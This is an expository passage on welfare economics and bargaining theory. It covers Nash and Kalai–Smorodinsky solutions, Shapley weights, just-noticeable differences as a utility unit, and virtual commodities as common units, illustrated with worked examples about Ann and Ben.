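John Nash had already found a rule that doesn't need a common unit at the start. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he considers two people who can trade but can't otherwise affect each other, so disagreement means no trade. He assumes they are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. He sets both utilities to 0 at the disagreement point, leaves the units free, and requires the solution to meet four conditions.

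- **Scale invariance:** changing the unit of either person's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- **Efficiency:** no other feasible agreement is better for both people.
- **Symmetry:** if the problem looks the same from both sides, both people gain the same amount.
- **Independence:** if people would choose an agreement from a large set, they still choose it when some of the other agreements become unavailable.

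The independence condition shares its name with Arrow's IIA, but it is about removing options while everyone's preferences and the disagreement point stay fixed.

Nash proves that only one rule meets these conditions. It picks the agreement x that maximises the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point d:

[u₁(x) − u₁(d)] × [u₂(x) − u₂(d)].

If we replace u₁ with au₁ + b, the constant b cancels and every product is multiplied by a, so the same agreement still has the highest product.

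Suppose Ann and Ben get option D if they disagree. On the zero–one scales, A is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and B is worth 0.1 to Ann and 1 to Ben. A lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise gives Ann an expected utility of 0.1 + 0.9p and Ben 1 − p. The product of these expected utilities is 0.1 + 0.8p − 0.9p², which is highest at p = 4/9. Ann's expected utility is then 0.5 and Ben's is 5/9.

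Nash's proof also works on this example. We multiply Ann's utilities by 2 and Ben's by 1.8, so that each gets exactly 1 from the lottery. A is now worth 2 to Ann and 0 to Ben, B is worth 0.2 and 1.8, C is worth 0 and 1.8, and D is worth nothing to either. No option gives the two of them a total of more than 2. If one did, mixing a small chance of it into the lottery would raise the product of their utilities above 1, but the lottery already gives the highest possible product.

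In a larger, hypothetical problem, Ann and Ben can have any two non-negative utilities that add up to at most 2. This problem is symmetric, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 1. If we remove the pairs of utilities that aren't really available, the lottery that gives each of them 1 remains, so by independence they still choose it.

The rescaling in the proof implies an exchange rate. Ben's range has become 1.8 and Ann's 2, so his weight w is 0.9.

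### Equal shares of the best attainable gain

Nash's independence condition has an awkward consequence. Suppose that in a different dispute Ann's favourite option gives her 1 and Ben 0, Ben's favourite gives her 0 and him 1, and a compromise gives each of them 0.75. Disagreement gives both 0, and Nash's rule picks the compromise. Then a new option becomes available that gives Ann 1 and Ben 0.7. For any level of utility Ann might receive, the most Ben can get is now at least as high as before, and often higher. Nash's rule still switches to the new option, and Ben drops from 0.75 to 0.7.

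Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derive a different rule by keeping efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replacing independence with a monotonicity condition that excludes results like this one. If new agreements leave Ann's range of possible gains unchanged and never reduce the most Ben could get for any given gain of Ann's, Ben must not end up worse off, and the same holds with their roles reversed.

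Under the resulting rule, each person's maximum gain is the most they could gain without making the other worse off than under disagreement. Both people get the same fraction of their own maximum, and that fraction is as large as possible. In the dispute with the new option, each gets about 0.77, so Ben gains slightly from the change.

If D is the disagreement point, Ann and Ben can each gain at most 1. For them to get equal fractions of their maximum gains, 0.1 + 0.9p must equal 1 − p, so p = 9/19 and each gets 10/19 of their maximum.

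To derive this from the axioms, suppose at first that B is available only as part of this lottery. The options are then A, C, D, the lottery and mixtures of these. A and C mirror each other, so the problem is symmetric, and Ann and Ben choose the lottery. Making B available on its own adds options without changing either person's maximum, so by monotonicity neither Ann nor Ben can end up worse off. But no feasible agreement gives one of them more than 10/19 without giving the other less, so the lottery remains the solution.

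The scale is the same as in relative utilitarianism, except that the zero is the disagreement point. Kalai and Smorodinsky equalise the rescaled gains, while relative utilitarianism adds them up and chooses B.

### Weights that make fairness and efficiency agree

In the conference paper *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967, published in 1969), Shapley observes that people in negotiations compare utilities either to get the highest total or to share the gains fairly. Shapley accepts an outcome only if some set of weights makes it satisfy both aims at once.

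For Ann and Ben, a fair share means an equal split of the weighted gains. At any weight for Ben other than 0.9, either A or B alone has the highest total, and one person gets all or nearly all of it. At 0.9, A, B and every lottery between them total 1, so we can choose the lottery that gives each person half. That lottery picks A with probability 4/9, which gives Ann 0.5 and Ben 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

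This is also Nash's solution, as it always is with two people. Raising Ben's weight moves the outcome with the highest total towards B but moves the equal split towards A, for the same reason that a heavier unit gave Matthew fewer nights. Shapley's weight is the one that makes these two outcomes the same.

An example of barter from Nash's 1950 article shows how the two requirements differ. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, while Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 of his units and Jack gains 5 of his. This exchange has the highest weighted total if one of Jack's units is worth anything from 2 to 3 of Bill's. Below 2, the ball should stay with Bill, and above 3, the knife should stay with Jack. The gains are also equal only if one of Jack's units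 is worth 12/5 = 2.4 of Bill's.

Shapley designed the procedure for any number of people. Given a set of weights, we pretend that people can hand weighted utility to one another like money, and calculate everyone's fair share. This share, now called the Shapley value, is what a person adds to the group on average over all the orders in which people might join. With two people, it is the average of what someone can secure alone and what they add by joining the other. If a feasible outcome gives everyone exactly that share without transfers, we accept it. According to Hart (1994), Harsanyi had already proposed a solution for such games, but it was quite complex, and Shapley's was easier to work with.

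### What happens if they don't agree

All these rules need a disagreement point, and the musicians' case shows how much the result depends on it. With Luce and Raiffa's numbers, Matthew's share of the nights is as follows.

| If Luke and Matthew don't agree | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both play every night | 93% | 64% |
| Neither plays | 69% | 56% |
| Each gets only what he can guarantee himself | 61% | 55% |
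| They play on alternate nights | 50% | 50% |

A starting point based on what each player can guarantee himself ignores what the players can do to each other, so it is less neutral than it may look. Luce and Raiffa illustrate this with a game in which each player can guarantee an average of 0. From that starting point, the problem is symmetric and Nash's rule gives each player 2.5. But the second player has a strategy that leaves the first with a choice between two outcomes. One is worth 1 to the first player and 4 to the second, and the other is worth −4 to the first and −1 to the second. If the first player's only way to resist is to bring about the worse outcome, that outcome is the real disagreement point. Nash's rule then gives him 1 and the second player 4.

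*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) made threats part of the theory. Each player first chooses what to do if the talks fail, and the two then bargain from the outcome that these threats would produce. Luke and Matthew both threaten to play every night, which gives Matthew 13 nights out of 14. Braithwaite acknowledged that even under his own scheme Matthew does better only because he prefers both playing to silence, while Luke prefers silence. It is hard to see why being able to bear the noise should entitle Matthew to more nights.

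Ann can also exploit a threat. If disagreement gives her a utility of a and Ben b, Nash's rule selects A with probability

p = (0.8 + a − 0.9b) / 1.8,

provided that the result lies between 0 and 1. Merely listing option E, worth 0 to Ann and −1 to Ben, has no effect on Nash's solution as long as D remains the disagreement point. But if Ann can impose E when the talks fail, the probability of A rises from 4/9 to 17/18. The threat costs her nothing, since E is no worse for her than D. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, it raises the probability of A from 9/19 to 9/14.

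### An exchange rate that depends on the options

Ben's weight stays at 0.9 when the disagreement point changes from D to E, although the outcome is much worse for him. Along the line of lotteries between A and B, Ann loses 0.9 for every unit that Ben gains, and Ben's weight always equals this rate when Nash's solution lies strictly between A and B. The weight is therefore closer to an exchange rate between their utilities than to a measure of how much Ben enjoys things. If B were worth 0.2 to Ann instead of 0.1, Ben's weight would fall to 0.8, even if nothing about Ben had changed.

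Adding an option can also change the weight. If the earlier compromise, worth 0.9 to each person, were available, it would be Nash's solution. Their gains would then be equal without reweighting, so Ben's weight would be 1. At that weight B beats A, although the two options tied before and neither person has changed their mind about them.

Weights that change from one problem to the next can leave everyone worse off. Suppose Ann and Ben have two separate disputes. Winning the first is worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Ben, winning the second is worth 1 to Ann and 10 to Ben, and losing is worth nothing. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both settle each dispute with a coin toss, so each person expects a total of 5.5. If Ann won the first dispute and Ben the second, each would get 10. They can reach that result by negotiating over both disputes at once, but someone would have to know in advance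 which disputes to combine.

Luce and Raiffa describe a related problem that arises when one person has little at stake. Suppose Ben could gain 1 and Ann only a tiny amount. If both can have their maximum, Ben gets 1. If one person's gain comes at the other's expense, a scale-invariant and symmetric rule gives each of them half of their maximum, so Ben gets a half. As Ann's stake shrinks towards nothing, both problems approach one in which only Ben has anything to gain, but his payoff stays at 1 in the first and at a half in the second. Ann can therefore deprive Ben of half of what he wants, however little she cares.

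### A lottery that is better than both its prizes

Harsanyi's observer would never strictly prefer one of these lotteries to both A and B. If the observer ranks B at least as high as A, the independence axiom implies that B is at least as good as any lottery between them. Nash's product is 0 for A and 0.1 for B, but 0.28 for the lottery with p = 4/9, so a society that ranked options by this product would strictly prefer the lottery to both A and B. No vNM utility function represents such a ranking. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also favors a lottery over both A and B, because no certain option gives Ann and Ben equal fractions of their maximum gains.

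An observer who gives Ben a weight of 0.9 could accept the lottery, but would be just as happy with A for certain. The weighted sum therefore can't explain why 4/9 is the right probability.

One defence of the lottery is that it gives Ann and Ben each a real chance, which they may reasonably care about. But if the lottery yields B, Ann can point out that society still ranks the lottery above B, and ask for another draw. If that draw yields A, Ben can do the same. They therefore need to commit to the result in advance, even though the ranking no longer supports it after the draw.

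If Ann and Ben can't use a lottery, B has the higher product and gives the worse-treated person the larger share of their maximum, so both rules would favour B if applied directly to the list of options. But the derivations above relied on lotteries, so they no longer support either rule.

### Comparing welfare or settling a dispute

These rules can be read as ways of finding out how people's utilities compare. In the published version of his paper, Shapley (1988) calls interpersonal comparison a "nonbasic, derivative concept". He agrees that it is a poor foundation for a theory of group behaviour, but thinks it properly belongs in the solution implicitly. He also argues that people's rankings aren't enough for a theory of bargaining, because bargainers have to decide both what they want and how badly they want it.

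The resulting comparison is a poor guide to welfare, though. Nash considers two people who can pay each other and whose utility is proportional to money over the amounts at stake. His rule gives them equal profits in dollars. If Ben is poor and an extra dollar does him far more good than it does Ann, the rule still treats his dollar as equal to hers, because they can transfer money one for one. A utilitarian would instead compare how much good the dollar does each of them.

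Bargainers might instead start with a way of comparing their utilities. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) gives axioms under which they must be making such comparisons. Its solution keeps people's gains in the same ratio from one problem to the next. This prevents the exchange rate from shifting with the available options, but the ratio has to come from outside the bargaining problem.

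The other reading is that the rules provide a fair compromise without comparing people's utilities. Luce and Raiffa take this view. They imagine an arbiter who wants a scheme for settling disputes and calls it fair if it satisfies certain reasonable conditions. On this reading, Ben's weight of 0.9 is a by-product of the calculation. Ann and Ben can accept the lottery while disagreeing about which of them would gain more from it, or agreeing with Robbins that science can't answer that question.

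Luce and Raiffa don't think that Nash's solution predicts what rational bargainers will do. Nash also modelled negotiation as a game in which two people state demands, and each person gets what they demanded if the demands are compatible. This game usually has infinitely many equilibria, and Nash singled out his own solution by slightly smoothing the payoffs and then letting the smoothing vanish. Luce and Raiffa accept the mathematics but doubt that it would matter to the players.

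The compromise reading seems better, but it makes the choice of disagreement point a moral question. An arbiter who starts from both men playing every night rewards Matthew for tolerating noise. One who starts from silence rewards neither man for that, but still has to explain why they are entitled to silence. If the arbiter starts from the men playing on alternate nights, there is nothing left to bargain about, because no other plan is better for both.

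## Counting the smallest differences a person can notice

In a bargaining problem, adding an option can change Ben's weight even if nothing about Ben has changed. To avoid this, we might base the unit on what a person can notice. A just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that a person can reliably detect. If we count the JNDs between each person's worst option and each of the others, and treat every JND as equally important, we can add up different people's counts for each option.

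Suppose Ann notices 40 steps between her worst option and her best, and Ben notices 20 between his. The last column shows the result if we swap these two numbers.

| Option | Ann (40 steps) | Ben (20 steps) | Sum | Sum if Ann has 20 and Ben 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 24 | 42 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wins in the first case and B in the second. Ben's weight w is his number of steps divided by hers, so B wins if he notices more than nine tenths as many steps as she does.

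These invented numbers assume that the steps are evenly spaced along each person's vNM scale, so that B, a tenth of the way up Ann's range, is four steps above D, her worst option. The steps may not be evenly spaced. If 20 of Ann's 40 steps lay between D and B, then B would tie with A even if Ben had only 20 steps. The count therefore does more than set Ann's unit. It can also conflict with her choices among lotteries about how B compares with her other options.

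### Edgeworth's unit of pleasure

The idea became prominent in 1881, when the economist Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics*, tried to make utilitarianism a mathematical science. He measured an amount of happiness by its intensity, its duration and the number of people who enjoy it. Intensity, unlike the other two, had no obvious unit, so Edgeworth chose the just-perceivable increment of pleasure. He held that all such increments are "equateable", whatever the pleasure and whoever feels it, and called their equality "a first principle incapable of proof".

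Edgeworth offered an informal argument for the case of a single person. Suppose Ann prefers one just-perceivable increment of pleasure to another. The first must then be more pleasurable. But if she can perceive the difference, the first must consist of at least two increments, so it wasn't just-perceivable. Edgeworth admitted that this was not a real deduction. He compared his principle to the rule in probability theory that cases count as equally likely if we are equally undecided about them.

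To compare people, Edgeworth extended to everybody the principle that the smallest differences in pleasure a person can notice are equal. He was arguing against Jevons, who accepted calculations about one person's pleasures but not comparisons between people. Edgeworth replied that both involve the same kinds of difficulty. We may be less certain about other people's pleasures than about our own, he argued, but we can average over more observations.

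This reply works against someone who thinks that only comparisons between people are uncertain, but it doesn't justify the unit. In the argument about Ann, the same person experiences both increments and can prefer one of them. Nobody experiences both one of Ann's increments and one of Ben's, so there is no such preference to appeal to.

### How thresholds fix a scale

Edgeworth's unit was a feeling, but we can also define thresholds by what people choose. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce pointed out that nobody can tell a cup of coffee without sugar from the same cup with one grain in it, or one grain from two, and so on. If indifference were transitive, a person who is indifferent at each step would also be indifferent between no sugar and five spoonfuls, but most coffee drinkers prefer one to the other.

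Luce therefore replaced the usual ranking with what he called a semiorder. It has a utility function u and a threshold δ, and the person prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) − u(y) > δ.

Smaller differences leave the person indifferent. Strict preference is still transitive, but indifference no longer is.

In the standard theory of choice without lotteries, any function that puts the options in the right order represents a person's preferences, so the sizes of the differences between its values have no meaning. They gain meaning if the person notices a difference in utility only when it exceeds a threshold. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) gives an example in which x is between four and five thresholds better than y, and y is between one and two thresholds better than z. Every function that represents the same choices with the same threshold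 must agree on these ranges, so we can say that the person prefers x to y more strongly than y to z, even without lotteries.

The scale is only nearly unique, because two such functions can still differ within a single step. This hardly matters if Ann has 40 steps. If she had only five, B would be half a step above her worst option, and she couldn't tell it from C or D.

We can double both a person's utility, u, and the smallest utility difference they can notice, δ, without changing their choices. Dividing u by δ removes this arbitrary choice of scale and measures utility in just-noticeable differences (JNDs). This sets the unit but not the zero, which is enough for a utilitarian sum.

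### From equal steps to a sum

Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz developed the idea in *Social Welfare Functions Based on Individual Rankings* (1952). They assumed that each person can distinguish only finitely many levels of preference, and that moving up one level has the same ethical significance for everyone. They also required that renumbering a person's levels from a different starting point never changes the social ranking.

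These assumptions let us rank options by adding up people's levels. Suppose Ann is three levels higher under x than under y, and Ben is three levels higher under y than under x. We number Ann's levels from where she is under y, and Ben's from where he is under x. Then x gives them 3 and 0, and y gives them 0 and 3. The two options differ only in who is at which level, so they tie. Because gains and losses of the same number of levels cancel in this way, only the total affects the ranking.

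The count must include every level a person *could* distinguish, not just those that appear on a list of options. If we count only the levels that appear among the four original options, Ann has three and Ben has two, so A and B tie at 2. If we then add an option that Ann ranks between A and B, and that Ben likes exactly as much as A, A moves up a level for Ann and wins.

In 1975 Ng derived the sum of utilities as the measure of social welfare from an axiom about majorities. Under this axiom, x is socially better than y if nobody prefers y and at least half of the people prefer x. If the number of people is odd, just under half is enough, as long as at least one other person's underlying utility is no lower under x than under y. A noticeable gain for half the population therefore outweighs an unnoticeable loss for the other half.

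The axiom fixes the exchange rate between Ann's and Ben's utilities. If Ann gains slightly more than one JND while Ben loses exactly one, only she notices, so society is better off. If she gains exactly one and he loses slightly more, only he notices, so society is worse off. If small changes in utility never cause jumps in social welfare, a gain of one JND for Ann must exactly offset a loss of one for Ben.

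With four people, the same reasoning takes two rounds. The first and second people each gain one JND while the third and fourth each lose one. Then the first and third each gain one while the second and fourth each lose one. Neither round changes social welfare. Overall, the first person has gained two JNDs, the fourth has lost two, and the others are back where they started. So gains and losses cancel between any two people, however large the group.

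Argenziano and Gilboa consider people who each receive a bundle of goods, and assume that society's preferences, like each person's, have a threshold. Their axiom, Consistency, applies when only one person's bundle changes, so it doesn't require weighing one person against another. If only Ann's bundle changes, society prefers the new allocation exactly when Ann does, and is indifferent if she can't tell the difference.

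Suppose we raise Ann's utility by exactly one JND. She doesn't notice, so society doesn't either. If we raise it by slightly more, she does notice, and so does society. One of Ann's thresholds must therefore move society's utility by exactly one social threshold, whatever bundle Ben has. The same is true of Ben's thresholds. Starting from any allocation, we can then move people up or down one JND at a time and keep count, which gives

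W = c + (δ₀/δ₁)u₁ + (δ₀/δ₂)u₂ + …,

where δ₀ is society's threshold and δᵢ is person i's. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their JND.

The formula is exact only for allocations that differ by a whole number of JNDs for each person. For allocations in between, the theorem requires only that society's utility be continuous and increase with each person's utility.

Consistency is a stronger extension of the Pareto condition than it looks, mainly because of its second half, which requires society to ignore every difference Ann doesn't notice. Without that requirement, society could be more sensitive than she is, and could give her two or three times Ben's weight. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that the axiom implicitly compares people's JNDs. They also show that if society had no threshold of its own, the axiom would be replaced by an explicit anonymity condition, under which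 it doesn't matter who gains one JND. Someone who thinks that Ann's JNDs matter more than Ben's would reject that condition, and has the same reason to reject Consistency.

### How the two derivations differ

Argenziano and Gilboa call their result weighted utilitarianism, while Ng calls his unweighted. In a later comparison of the two papers, Ng explains that they differ only in normalisation. He measures everyone's utility in JNDs from the start and then adds. Argenziano and Gilboa allow each person's utility function to have a different threshold, so they have to divide each person's utility by that threshold before adding.

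The two results differ in scope. Consistency is plausible only if each person cares about nothing except their own bundle of private goods. If Ben envies Ann or dislikes her smoking, a change in her bundle can affect him even if his own stays the same. Both Ann and Ben care about each of their original options, so Consistency doesn't cover those options, but Ng's majority axiom does. Ng suggests holding other people's *utility levels* fixed instead of their bundles. The proof still works, but we may no longer be able to tell from consumer choices alone when those levels are unchanged.

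Argenziano and Gilboa think their axiom is easier to accept than Ng's. They object that Ng's axiom relies on counting people, which comes close to assuming that utilities should be added, and that it lets society take things from people who don't notice. If Ben wouldn't notice losing a cent and Ann would notice gaining one, Ng's axiom requires giving Ben's cent to Ann.

Ng answers that most voting methods count people too, and that the sum derived by Argenziano and Gilboa would approve the same transfer. The second claim is nearly right. The society in their model has its own threshold, so it would strictly prefer the transfer only if Ann's gain exceeded Ben's loss by more than one just-noticeable difference. But it would approve some transfers that Ben doesn't notice.

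Neither result justifies taking a cent from everyone in the country to make Ann rich merely because nobody notices the loss. Ng's axiom requires about half the population to gain noticeably. The sum also counts losses too small to notice. If a thousand people each lose a third of a JND, Ann has to gain more than 333 JNDs to offset this.

### Using choice noise as the unit

A person comparing two similar weights picks the heavier one more often as the difference between them grows, so there is no exact size at which the difference suddenly becomes noticeable. Psychologists usually set the threshold at the difference that people judge correctly 75% of the time. For preferences, the corresponding unit is the gap in utility at which someone picks the option they like better with a set probability.

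A common assumption is that the chance of choosing x over y is

1 / (1 + e^(−[u(x) − u(y)]/s)),

where s measures how noisy the person's choices are. With s = 1 for everyone, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train language models on human comparisons. The 75% threshold is then s times the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1s. At 90% it is about 2.2s. Changing the required probability therefore changes everyone's threshold by the same factor and leaves Ben's weight alone.

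That is true only if everyone's errors follow the same curve. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 40 JNDs, so that B wins by 44 to 40. Ben then gets distracted and picks at random 30% of the time, but otherwise chooses as before. To reach 75% overall, he must now choose correctly about 86% of the time when paying attention. This requires a gap of about 1.8s instead of 1.1s, so his 40 steps become about 25 and A wins. Ben's weight has fallen by almost two fifths, even though he wants B as much as before.

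Argenziano and Gilboa instead use the probabilities to extend the sum beyond whole numbers of JNDs. A lower required probability gives a smaller threshold, and the steps become arbitrarily small as the probability approaches 50%. If Consistency holds at every probability, and further axioms link the different thresholds, the sum holds everywhere.

### The connoisseur

Counting just-noticeable differences agrees with some common judgements. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that a disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres from the car park, while a healthy driver hardly notices them, so the disabled driver should get the nearest space. An extra dollar a day makes an obvious difference to someone who is starving, but probably not to someone who already spends $500 a day. Counting noticeable differences therefore supports progressive taxation without a separate assumption about how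 much money matters to rich and poor people.

A person can notice more differences than someone else without caring more about them. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine dividing two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary, between a connoisseur and a layperson. The connoisseur notices many steps in quality between the wines and the layperson notices few or none, so by this method the connoisseur should get the better bottle. They admit that such conclusions can seem outrageous.

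A partial answer is that the theory counts steps in preference. Someone who can tell thirty wines apart but is equally happy with any of them has no JNDs between them. This doesn't help with a taster who reliably picks the better wine but would hardly mind getting the worse one. We could count steps in happiness instead, as Edgeworth intended, but then we could no longer identify the unit from choices alone. Ng (1997) argues that economists should prefer objective concepts where these are sufficient, but shouldn't avoid subjective ones.

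Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the example seems unfair because the layperson could learn to appreciate wine, and may have been too poor to do so. In their two-period model, drinking good wine today makes a person more sensitive to it tomorrow. Maximising the total number of JNDs may then mean giving the layperson some of the good wine now, even though the connoisseur would notice it more. The argument becomes stronger if there are more periods in which to benefit.

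This answers the complaint about unequal opportunities, but it doesn't show that a person with more JNDs cares more. In the last period, the good wine still goes mainly to whoever notices it most, and a layperson who is slow to learn may never get much.

Edgeworth accepted unequal shares. He compared the problem to distributing fuel among engines of different efficiency to get the most energy. Once everyone has enough to reach zero happiness, the next resources go to those with the greatest capacity for pleasure, until further amounts would do more good for the next group. He did not think this justified extreme deprivation, because refined pleasures couldn't make up for it.

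Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, describes how Edgeworth used supposed differences in capacity to defend privileges of class and sex, and argues that this inequality was part of Edgeworth's system from the start. Edgeworth considered the objection that such differences come from education, but dismissed it by appealing to heredity. Argenziano and Gilboa's reply instead assumes that people can acquire sensitivity. Edgeworth inferred capacity mainly from a taste for "higher" pleasures, without counting anyone's JNDs, so the apparent precision of the unit did not support his social rankings.

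We can test whether JNDs measure strength of preference without comparing people. Suppose Ann notices thirty steps between a poor wine and a fine one, but only ten between having a toothache and not having one. If every step is equally large, she must prefer the fine wine with a toothache to the poor wine without one. Most people would rather be rid of the toothache. If Ann would too, no utility function with a single threshold represents her preferences, and we can't learn what is better even for her by counting her steps.

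Edgeworth's argument about a single person would imply that the toothache must contain more steps. But we have to observe how many steps Ann can distinguish, and can't settle it by definition. Edgeworth conceded that people don't yet treat all their units of pleasure equally, and that equal treatment is an ideal limit of evolution. A defender of JNDs could restrict the count to goods of one kind, such as wines, but most social decisions involve several kinds.

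Pain raises a similar problem. According to Weber's law, which holds approximately for many sensations, the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus (the just-noticeable difference, or JND) is proportional to the stimulus's strength. If this applied to a painful stimulus, reducing its strength from 8 to 7 would remove only about a fifth as many JNDs as reducing it from 2 to 1. A doctor who counted JNDs would then have reason to treat the milder pain first, which seems wrong if the severe pain is near the limit of what that patient can bear.

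### Thresholds for policies and whole lives

Psychologists have measured thresholds for weights, sounds, tastes and many other stimuli, but there seems to be no comparable evidence for policies or whole lives. Argenziano and Gilboa claim only that choices contain the necessary information in principle, and their examples about parking and income are conjectures. Ng says that market data usually aren't fine enough, so experiments may be needed.

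It is hard to see how anyone could run these experiments. A psychologist can find a threshold for weights by presenting the same pair many times and recording the errors, but nobody can live two lives many times and report which was better. We could present written descriptions instead, but then we would partly be measuring how well people read. Ben may not feel any difference between spending $500 and $501 a day, but if we offer him the choice in writing, he can compare the numbers and will choose $501 every time. His threshold for money on paper is a cent or less, as it is for anyone who reads carefully, rich or poor. The argument for progressive taxation depends on thresholds in what people experience, which these choices don't reveal.

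Ng thinks we can avoid most of these comparisons in practice. He recommends judging individual projects by total gains and losses in money, and leaving equality to the tax system. In his example, a project costs the poor $5 million and benefits the rich by $8 million. If the rich then pay $7 million more in tax and the poor receive $6 million more in subsidies, each group gains $1 million overall. This works only if the government makes the transfers. Ng also acknowledges that deciding how progressive the tax system should be still requires comparing people's utilities.

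## Using a shared good or a special preference structure as the unit

Ng's advice to judge projects by gains and losses in money treats a dollar as everyone's unit. One assumption about preferences makes this look natural. Suppose Ann and Ben each care about their own money and about which option goes ahead, and the most they would pay for an option doesn't depend on how much money they have. We can then write each person's utility as

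u = v(option) + money.

Economists call such preferences quasilinear. If we give Ann or Ben t more dollars, that person's utility rises by t, whatever else they have.

Suppose Ann would pay up to $180 to get A instead of B, and Ben would pay up to $100 to get B instead of A. A has the higher total when we add their utilities in dollars. Ann's whole range is worth $200 to her and Ben's is worth $100 to him, so his weight w is 0.5. If money can change hands, we can defend choosing A without comparing anyone's feelings, because Ann could pay Ben $140 to accept A and both would prefer that to B. But if she doesn't pay him, Ben is left worse off with A, which he would have paid up to $100 to avoid.

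Now suppose Ben is poor and a dollar does him ten times as much good as it does Ann. His loss then outweighs her gain, so B is the better choice. We can't infer this from their preferences. Quasilinear preferences imply that each extra dollar is worth as much to Ben as the one before, but not that it is worth as much to him as to Ann.

The assumption is also unrealistic over large differences in wealth, since people usually pay more for the same thing when they have more money. Suppose instead that a person's utility is v(option) + ln(money), so that they would give up a fixed share of their wealth for an option rather than a fixed sum. An extra t dollars no longer raises their utility by t, but multiplying their money by eᵗ does, because ln(eᵗ × money) = ln(money) + t. The unit is now a fixed proportional increase in wealth instead of a dollar.

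### A unit that need not be a good

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, let the unit be any transformation that works in this way. They call it a virtual commodity. Let x be a state of society, such as an allocation of goods or a lottery over options. A virtual commodity is a family of transfer functions φₜ, where φₜ(x) is the state we reach by "adding t units" to x. Whenever the transfers are feasible, these functions must satisfy

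φ₀(x) = x and φₛ(φₜ(x)) = φₛ₊ₜ(x).

Adding zero units changes nothing, and adding t units and then s more has the same effect as adding s + t at once. Giving everyone t dollars meets both conditions, and so does multiplying everyone's wealth by eᵗ.

A virtual commodity is a unit for the utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every feasible amount t. Several people's utilities are interpersonally comparable, on this definition, if a single virtual commodity is a unit for all of them.

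To serve as a unit for someone's preferences, a virtual commodity must be something the person always wants more of, and adding the same amount of it to two states must never reverse the person's ranking of them. Caradonna and Raines prove that any virtual commodity with these properties is a unit for some utility function that represents the person's preferences, and that this function is unique up to an additive constant. Conversely, every sufficiently smooth utility function has such a unit, so choosing a virtual commodity amounts to choosing a utility function.

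A common unit has to be something everyone wants more of, and some groups have no such thing. Suppose Ann and Ben divide fixed amounts of cake and wine, and each cares only about their own share. Once the division is efficient, any change that one likes hurts the other, so they have no common unit. To find one, we would have to consider states with more cake or wine in total.

Caradonna and Raines offer a test for whether a given list of utility functions has a common unit. It uses each person's gradient at a state, which records how fast their utility changes as we move away from that state in each direction. Under a mild regularity condition, the utilities have a common unit exactly when, at every state, no combination of the gradients with weights that sum to 1 (some possibly negative) equals zero. A common unit requires this because a small change that raises everybody's utility at a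 rate of 1 also raises any such weighted sum of utilities at a rate of 1, so the same combination of gradients can't be zero.

For example, suppose Dan ranks all states exactly as Ann does, but we write his utilities twice as large as hers. Twice her gradient minus his is zero, and the weights 2 and −1 sum to 1, so Ann and Dan have no common unit. People who rank all states alike must therefore have the same scale. This definition excludes the possibility, which Harsanyi allowed, that two such people differ in how much utility they get. But Caradonna and Raines claim only that a planner can consistently treat comparable utilities as amounts of one thing, not that these utilities measure what people feel.

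The test rules out much less when preferences differ. Ann's and Ben's original numbers pass it, and they still pass if we multiply Ben's by 100.

### One group, several units

We can see how much the choice of unit matters by treating lotteries over the original four options as the states. D is worst for both Ann and Ben, so both like any change that replaces some of the chance of D with a chance of B. Three possible units are:

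| One more unit means | Resulting scale | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| more chance of B and less of D | Ben's weight is 0.1 | A wins |
| more chance of A and of C, in equal parts, and less of D | Ben's weight is 1 | B wins |
| the same percentage increase in the chances of A, B and C, and less of D | logarithms of utilities | a lottery between A and B wins |

Moving one percentage point of probability from D to B raises Ann's zero–one utility by 0.001 and Ben's by 0.01. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten makes these gains equal and gives the numbers in the original table. If we instead move the point from D to an even mixture of A and C, Ann and Ben both gain 0.005, so their zero–one utilities already have a common unit. If the mixture contains A in proportion α, Ben's weight relative to Ann's is α/(1 − α). The choice of α can therefore give Ben any positive weight, and B wins once α exceeds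 about 47%.

The third unit is an equal percentage increase in the chances of A, B and C. Since D has utility 0, this increase raises Ann's and Ben's utilities by the same percentage, which adds the same amount to the logarithm of each. The planner therefore maximises the sum of the logarithms, which is equivalent to maximising the product of the two utilities. This is Nash's rule with D as the disagreement point.

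Caradonna and Raines prove the general result for lotteries over sums of money, assuming that everyone prefers more money to less. If the unit moves probability in a fixed direction that everyone likes, adding the comparable utilities gives Harsanyi's weighted sum, and the direction determines the weights. If the unit moves probability from the smallest prize to the largest, everyone's utilities have the same range and the result is relative utilitarianism. If it lowers the chance of the smallest prize and raises all the other chances in proportion, the result is the Nash welfare function, the product of people's gains over the worst prize. When a group's preferences are varied enough, the only other common units combine a fixed shift with a proportional change.

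In such a group, squares or square roots of vNM utilities have no common unit. Caradonna and Raines see this as an answer to critics who complain that only convenience singles out vNM utilities. It is only a partial answer, because if well-being were the square of vNM utility, as in Sen's objection to Harsanyi, it would still be well-being despite lacking such a unit.

The requirement does restrict the weights in a large group. A shift of probability among four options takes three numbers to describe, so if the unit is such a shift, three numbers determine the weights of a million people. But the resulting weights may be hard to defend, because someone who gains very little from the chosen shift gets an enormous weight in every other decision, just as Ann's utilities count tenfold when the unit is a chance of B.

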